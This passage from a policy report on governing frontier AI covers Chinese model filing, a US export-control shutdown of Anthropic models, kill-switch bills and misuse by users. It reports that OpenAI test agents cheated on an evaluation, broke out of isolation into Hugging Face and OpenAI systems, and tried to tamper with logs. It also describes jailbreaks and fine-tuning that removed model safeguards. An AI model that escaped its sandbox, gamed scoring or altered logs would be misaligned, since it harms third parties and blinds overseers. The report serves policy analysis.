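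An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise the message board existed. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI then resumed testing the models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. By 8 July the agents had recreated the board.

The test they were taking had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face account passwords exposed online, and over the next few days the agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four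 private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Checking the model's identity would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the model it meant to run. An audit before release would not have helped either, because OpenAI was not going to release the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* blames poor isolation and the decision to reduce the safeguards. It argues that the models followed their instructions, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how developers run their models.

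OpenAI accepts that its isolation failed but also blames the training. The agents had learned to cheat and rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then considered the goal of solving the task. Better isolation might well have prevented the break-in, but the model would still have looked for ways out. An auditor would need to examine both the sandboxes and the training record.

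The auditor could not assume that the logs were accurate either. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, writes in a post of the same title (2026) that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. Developers would need to keep logs for auditors where the models cannot alter them.

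Other developers besides OpenAI have this problem. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

The first note on OpenAI's message board appeared more than eight weeks before the agents found the Hugging Face passwords. An inspector with continuous access to the training logs would have had that long to raise the alarm. Noticing the problem might not have been easy, since OpenAI saw the full pattern only after it had improved its monitoring tools and knew what to look for.

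## Enforcing rules on domestic developers: China's filing and testing system

Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China has had to file it with the government first and show that it passes a set of tests. No other state has put as many models through a compulsory check. American and British reviewers still need a developer's invitation to test a model, and the EU's inspectors have barely begun, so China provides the best evidence of what a government gains from routine inspection.

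By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so it rose by 497 in ten months.

### Which services have to file

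The filing duty comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that it applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". Both phrases are imprecise, but they clearly cover a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics.

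A company that offers its own model files it through the local internet regulator, and the national regulator completes the filing. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has filed only needs to register with the local regulator, and 955 apps and functions had done so by the end of October. Every app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. An inspector can see which model an app is supposed to use, though the number does not prove that the app uses it.

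The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory's research model, a bank's internal assistant and a service sold only abroad need not be filed, however capable they are. China thus selects services by their audience, while the EU uses computing power.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a lawyers' guide to Chinese AI regulation, describes two older sets of rules that also apply, one from 2022 on recommendation algorithms and one from 2023 on synthetic text, images and sound. Both require companies with influence over public opinion to file their algorithms. Companies must give the type of algorithm, its field of use and their own assessment of it, so officials receive a description rather than the code. Under the Interim Measures, officials can also ask a provider to explain where its training data came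 from, how much there was, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works, and the provider has to give them technical help.

### What the provider has to show

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the tests. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies often help to write technical standards, and they know what is feasible, but these companies were helping to write the tests for their own models.

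The provider begins by sampling each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must keep licences, contracts and collection records, and filter all the data before training. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard does not define a reasonable proportion.

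The assessment then uses three question banks. One tests whether the model's answers are acceptable, another contains questions it should refuse, and a third contains questions it should not refuse. The assessor draws random samples and marks the results.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
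| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main question bank has to cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include stolen trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes.

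The exam includes questions that a model must answer, and these have to cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A company therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, because a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive would fail.

The 90% threshold also applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a provider with a poor model should fail even if its filter is excellent. This pushes providers to build political compliance into the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model.

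For the other requirements, the assessor mostly reads documents. The standard requires regular checks for backdoors, for example, but the assessor only has to confirm that the company has a method for finding them and a record of using it. Despite China's legal power over developers, the standard assessment consists of black-box questions, samples of the data and paperwork, and none of the model tests involves examining the weights.

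### Official testing and approval

Officials also test models themselves rather than relying entirely on the company's own marking. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local branches of the internet regulator were reviewing training data and asking models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot batches of questions. Many of the questions were about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and had to ask its peers what to change.

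The process seems to have become easier since then. GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026 and that the city now gives applicants one-on-one guidance. This helps companies, but officials who guide a company through the tests may be less inclined to fail it.

Two months is still a long time relative to a model's lifespan. The standard tells companies to reassess their own models after "important" updates but does not define "important". In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded a change in the filing details of only one service. Developers revise their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently go ahead on the company's own assessment.

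### Penalties after approval

After filing, providers must still update their lists of banned keywords every week and their question banks every month. The standard also calls for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. The rules also cover models that run on phones, which must screen their answers for keywords, keep safety logs and update the keyword list whenever the phone is online.

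Under the Interim Measures, officials can warn a provider, order it to correct a fault, or suspend the service if it refuses. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is much lower than the EU's maximum. For a company whose customers are all in China, suspension is a more serious threat than the fine. Providers can also face prison. The January issue of 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports an appeal hearing in the country's first case of an AI provider sentenced over obscene content.

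The regulator also runs campaigns against products already in use. The bulletin's July issue, also from 植德律师事务所, reports that the first stage of the 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The register held only 2,200 services and apps at the end of October, so many of the 14,000 must have been operating outside it, unless the campaign counted very small products separately. A company can apparently launch without filing, but it runs a real risk of being caught.

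The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the standard, has doubts about how far officials can enforce its stricter demands while companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Checking that a company has the right to use every copyrighted work in its training data would be much harder than testing how its chatbot answers questions about Xi Jinping.

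### How Chinese models answer political questions

If the system works, it should work best on political content, which has the most test questions and gets the closest attention. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this in November 2025 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. It asked the model questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with.

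The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, a DeepSeek model. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

The gap between languages is hard to reconcile with the standard's requirement that question banks cover every language a service supports. Developers may write most of their questions in Chinese, or officials may care less about what foreigners read. The gap may also have little to do with the exam, because a model trained on Chinese websites would pick up official views from them anyway. The standard also doesn't measure whether a model agrees with talking points, and a model could contradict the party's account of an event in English without inciting anyone to subversion.

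A later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, gave a similar result in a different test. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) compared it with DeepSeek V3.2 and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that K2.5 refused politically sensitive Chinese questions more often than the American models but less often than DeepSeek's. Clark objects that he saw no matching test on subjects sensitive in the West. Without one, it is hard to distinguish censorship from the ordinary caution any model might show about its own country's disputes.

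Both tests suggest that the state has influenced what Chinese models say about politics, at least in Chinese. Neither shows how much of this is due to the filing system, since nobody has tested comparable models from before and after a filing.

### Requests about weapons and hacking

On weapons, however, the same evaluation found that K2.5 had about the same dual-use abilities (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) as the two American models but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Clark singles out questions about dangerous virology. An automated audit also found K2.5 much more likely than the American models to cooperate with misuse. K2.5 was competent at hacking, but less capable than the American models.

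The researchers then tried to remove the safeguards K2.5 did have. The model initially refused every request in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. After an expert spent about ten hours and less than $500 fine-tuning it, it refused only 5%. It gave detailed instructions for building bombs and making chemical weapons, and kept nearly all of its other abilities.

Some of the researchers were on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, whose model was in the comparison, and Clark co-founded the company. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use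 biology tasks that SaferAI set.

But a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well it protects against this kind of misuse. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, with higher scores for safer models. Anthropic and OpenAI lead with 85.7 and 82.4, but China's Z.ai scores 62.8, slightly above Google's 60.9. Alibaba and DeepSeek, also Chinese, score 53.6 and 29.2, compared with 37.5 for Meta and 9.4 for France's Mistral.

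Z.ai's respectable score seems to contradict SaferAI's finding, possibly because the requests were worded differently. The dashboard uses HarmBench questions that ask directly for help with causing chemical or biological harm, while SaferAI used tasks that could have a legitimate purpose. K2.5 likewise refused every HarmBench question but fewer of the more technical requests. Its developers had trained it to recognise openly malicious requests, which a capable attacker is unlikely to make.

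### Why the exam misses these dangers

None of the 31 risks listed in the Chinese standard mentions weapons or cyberattacks. An examiner could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism, national security or danger to another person's health, but the standard doesn't require such questions, so a company could pass with a bank of 2,000 questions that never mentions a pathogen.

The omission was probably deliberate. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document on which the standard is based, told providers to pay attention to the risk that models could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for this risk, and the requirements of the 2025 standard omit the warning. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses the spread of knowledge about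 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance, with no question bank or pass mark.

The standard may even discourage caution. Its rule is that providers should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. A question about how to make a virus spread more easily, phrased as a virologist might, is not obviously extreme, so a developer who followed the rule literally would let the model answer it.

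Another part of the explanation is that some harms are easier to measure than others. A clerk with a rulebook can tell whether an answer insults a national hero, but judging whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen takes specialists and perhaps laboratory trials with people, as the British institute found. A 90% pass mark also makes more sense for offensive remarks than for weapons. A regulator can tolerate a model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 political questions and expect it to improve, but 100 working recipes for nerve gas would be dangerous even if the other 900 answers were safe.

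China has researchers who can do such tests, but the filing exam does not use their expertise. Clark's *Import AI 422* describes a study of about 20 Chinese and Western models by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which concentrated on much the same dangers as Western researchers do and reached similar results. Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI have also run their own tests of the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

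The exemptions widen the gap because they apply to internal models, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The rules also barely address what foreigners do with downloaded weights. A pathogen made abroad could still reach China, though someone worried mainly about unrest at home might find this limited coverage reasonable.

The United States had no binding federal test for such refusals either, so government demands don't fully explain why American models refuse more. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invest in refusals, while Meta and Mistral apparently did less. Clark suggests another explanation, that more capable models tend to be safer, at least superficially, and points out that K2.5 did better than the weaker DeepSeek V3.2. GLM-5.2 fits this theory poorly, because it was highly capable and refused nothing. Chinese developers, like others, probably put their effort into the behaviour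 that they care about or that somebody checks, and in China the state checks political content.

### Steering without owning, and what it costs

The filing system is one of several ways Beijing directs companies it does not own. The Cairo Review calls this steering and says the state is building a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry. State-owned companies expand the supply of computing power, and government plans provide for model evaluation and national monitoring. Officials can also use special shares, and in October 2026 they proposed export controls on some AI technologies. With these tools, the state has little reason to take companies over.

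The argument fits the evidence on political content fairly well. Private companies wrote the keyword lists, trained the models and marked most of the tests, and the state got roughly the behaviour it wanted while spending very little.

The Cairo Review warns that state steering could become so heavy that it does some of the same damage as a takeover, driving away talented people and discouraging experiments. Unlike a takeover, this would happen gradually, and no one could point to a single decision as the mistake.

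There is little sign so far that the filing system has slowed Chinese AI development. The number of filings keeps rising, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. The shortage of advanced chips could easily explain the remaining gap. Filing is probably harder on small companies, which two months without revenue could put out of business, but the register lists only those that got through, so it doesn't show how many did not.

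Beijing might still expand its testing of AI models. The Cairo Review expects it to consider stricter measures, starting with tighter licensing, if a model enabled a serious cyberattack or helped someone with a biological weapon. In July 2026 the state planning commission also promised to speed up work on a general AI law. Officials would need little, if any, new power over companies to test for these dangers before an attack. They would need to add relevant questions to the test, find specialists to assess the answers, and stop exempting models that are not offered to the public.

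## Ordering a model out of service: the United States order of June 2026

The United States has no filing system like China's, but in June 2026 its government took two of the world's most capable models out of service in one evening. It issued an order under export-control law, which Congress designed mainly to keep military goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The order applied to one company, Anthropic, and lasted 18 days.

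### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing software flaws.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters against hacking to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a request that got slightly past them would usually still be harmless.

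Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the Trump administration.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

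Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, since neither a credit card nor a US address establishes citizenship. Within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone.

### How the models came back

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

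Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For several days, some people could use Mythos 5 but nobody could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes sense if the government was worried about who was using the models, since it could check a list of organisations but not millions of members of the public.

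The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The company had also made several promises, including earlier government access to future models, quick warnings about new ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for official testing. Few of these promises concerned repairing Fable 5. Withholding permission for Fable 5 had given the government a say over Anthropic's later releases.

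### How serious was the flaw?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that the White House was worried about China getting access to Mythos 5. Fable and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would have given any customer the hacking capabilities that Anthropic was reserving for its partners.

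Anthropic denied that the bypass came close to that. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company later gave the same task to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

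Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers did with the technique, and a more skilled attacker might have done more with it. But Anthropic named models that other people could test, whereas the government published no evidence. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what Amazon's technique could do.

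Sacks's account and Anthropic's might both be true, although Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that they cannot be. If Anthropic's engineers told officials that the bypass was too minor to justify pulling the model, Anthropic would remember giving a technical judgement, while the officials would remember a refusal.

### What the earlier reviews were worth

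In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely, and three days later the US government shut the model down over what seems to have been one.

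The reviewers may therefore have done their work well, but the government had not decided in advance which findings should keep a model off the market. If one narrow bypass was enough, neither Fable 5 nor its competitors should have been released, since the British institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Amazon's report did not justify a recall if only a universal jailbreak counted.

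A better audit could have given officials something to compare Amazon's report with. Krikorian says the administration instead told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order took effect. Even with a better audit, the government would still have needed emergency powers, because people keep inventing attacks after a model's release.

### What export control reaches

Commerce normally controls a technology by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter is quicker because officials tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had not previously used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

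Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a strange reason to cut off customers in a country like Canada, though it could plausibly justify cutting off customers in China.

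How well the law fits depends on what the government treats as the export:

- **Weights** fit best. Sending the file abroad is an export, and giving a foreign employee in California access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country. But customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would stop Anthropic's foreign engineers and leave its foreign customers free to carry on.
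- **Outputs** are arguable. The rules cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. It wouldn't include help with a tax return. A ban on all use would therefore make sense only if the company's filters could not separate the two.
- **Remote use** fits worst. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

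Lutnick's letter nonetheless applied to remote use. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later the government withdrew the order, leaving the legal question open.

The Biden administration had taken the narrower approach in January 2025, when it put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have made it harder to move a model's weights to a foreign data centre, but ordinary foreign customers could still have used the model. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

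### What the order achieved and what it cost

A host state can evidently stop a closed model within hours without owning a share of the company or holding a copy of the weights. The developer must be within the state's jurisdiction, control access to the model and fear prosecution. In this case, officials did not have to enter a data centre or understand how the model worked.

They also had no means of stopping only the dangerous uses. Krikorian complains that the order took a valuable tool from people who defend software. Mozilla's Firefox team had used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to fix 271 bugs in a single release. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. Their complaint is fair, although the models had already found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and developers had patched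 97. Defenders therefore had plenty to do during the weeks of the shutdown, though the models would have helped them work faster.

The order also shut out foreign staff who might have helped with the repair, until the exemption two weeks later. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American developers are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban excludes most of their engineers. That conclusion probably overstates the share excluded, because many immigrants are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule on exports to employees does not cover.

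GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could do everything described in Amazon's report. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. Because the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, some observers suspected that the order was punishment. Nobody has proved this, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

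The letter also seems to have reduced the need for later ones. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI did this at the government's request. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. Pre-release reviews under the June executive order were still formally voluntary, but every developer had just seen what the government could do to a company that disagreed with it.

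### Writing a standard

Before a government can switch off a model, Krikorian wants a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is statutory, transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

The threshold for a shutdown is the hardest part to write. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first point. The scale would give officials and developers specific criteria to debate, but the companies are writing it themselves, and a legislature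 would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

Several bills in Congress would set a threshold of some kind. Applying them to Fable 5 shows how differently they would work.

| Measure | When could the government stop a model? | Would it have covered the Fable 5 bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | When Commerce decides that the export needs a licence | Yes, if the law covers remote use |
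| AI Kill Switch Act | After a listed incident outside testing | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In an emergency, including one that an independent verifier reports | Only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, by refusing approval | Perhaps not, since testers had already examined Fable 5 |
| SAFE AI Act | Before release, or by emergency order | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary found the danger unacceptable |

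The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, has the clearest figures. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a private verifier that found such a risk to be imminent would have 72 hours to report it, which is a long time for an imminent danger.

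The MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, long before most of its other measures took effect. Until they did, the Secretary could halt a model without most of the rules meant to guide the decision, much as in June.

Any system of approvals also needs enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a similar proposal, which would require CAISI to keep pace with every leading release. It also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

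A statute can also protect developers too much. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Any binding criterion would take away some of the discretion that Lutnick had in June. Congress has to decide how much evidence officials should need before they act, given that they may have only hours to collect it.

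### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off particular users or shut a model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after any of four kinds of incident:

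1. A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
3. It conceals an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
4. It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it or by getting hold of its own weights.

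The response would have to be proportionate, so officials could slow a model down or suspend a few accounts instead of closing the whole service. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, and inspectors would check that it had obeyed. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

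The bill's procedure is much better than the one Anthropic got, but it addresses a different danger. In June the worry was that a person would misuse Fable 5, and none of the incidents listed in the bill had occurred. The bill also wouldn't change Commerce's existing powers, so Lutnick could still have sent his letter.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Homeland Security could reply that the exclusion ended when they left the controlled environment. But the bill applies only to companies that sell access to a covered model and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and OpenAI's research model had no customers. Read literally, the revenue rule could also exempt a product as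 new as Fable 5. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps.

Other critics doubt that the switch would work when needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown controls. The bill treats such behaviour as a reason for an order, but an order to the company would do little to stop a copy running elsewhere. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a successful shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on the model. The bill would have officials consider moving essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.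 Anthropic's customers had a similar fallback in June, because its older models kept running.

By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a separate kill switch bill, but no vote was expected soon. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, whereas Lutnick's power to send letters has no such deadline.

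## Preventing misuse by users and theft of the weights

In June 2026 the US government could stop all use of Fable 5 but had no way to stop only the harmful uses. Neither owning the model nor auditing it again would have helped, because a closed model has the same weights whether a hospital is using it to repair its network or a gang is using it to break into that network. Preventing misuse therefore depends on controlling who uses the model and what they ask it to do.

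### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while the model did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

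The group used accounts on Anthropic's own service and told the model it was a security firm testing its clients' defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The group did not steal or alter any weights, so an auditor who compared fingerprints that week would have found the service running the model it was supposed to run.

Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also warned the victims and the authorities, and later improved its filters against hacking. The response was fast, but it came too late for the organisations the group had already breached. The model's errors may have slowed the group more than the safeguards did at first. It exaggerated its findings and produced passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

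### How common AI-assisted attacks have become

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Investigators used to judge how dangerous attackers were partly by how many techniques they used, but that number was no longer a useful guide, because the least skilled people in the study used about 16 and the most skilled about 20.

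These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught and could study in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. This may mean that their stricter safeguards work, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only part of the summer, and an attacker can switch to a weaker model when Fable 5 blocks a request.

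On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) says the centre attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller buys or steals access to a closed model and sells it on. Neither kind of attacker has an account of their own for the developer to ban, because a downloaded model runs without one and a reseller's customers use someone else's.

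An attack can also be cheap enough that the attacker can afford many failures. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the centre's March 2026 calculation that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65, although no public model completed the whole attack.

The British centre found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The hacking software was also easy to detect, though future versions might not be. A government worried about attacks on hospitals might therefore prevent more of them by getting hospitals to update their software than by policing what people type into chatbots. This would not work for pathogens, because the human immune system can't be updated like software.

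### Controls on users and requests

A state can leave these controls to the developer, run them itself, or set a standard and inspect how well the developer meets it.

| Measure | What a state could do | Cost in privacy | Cost in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Require them, or run a digital identity service | Link people's names to what they ask | Exclude people without documents; miss stolen and resold accounts |
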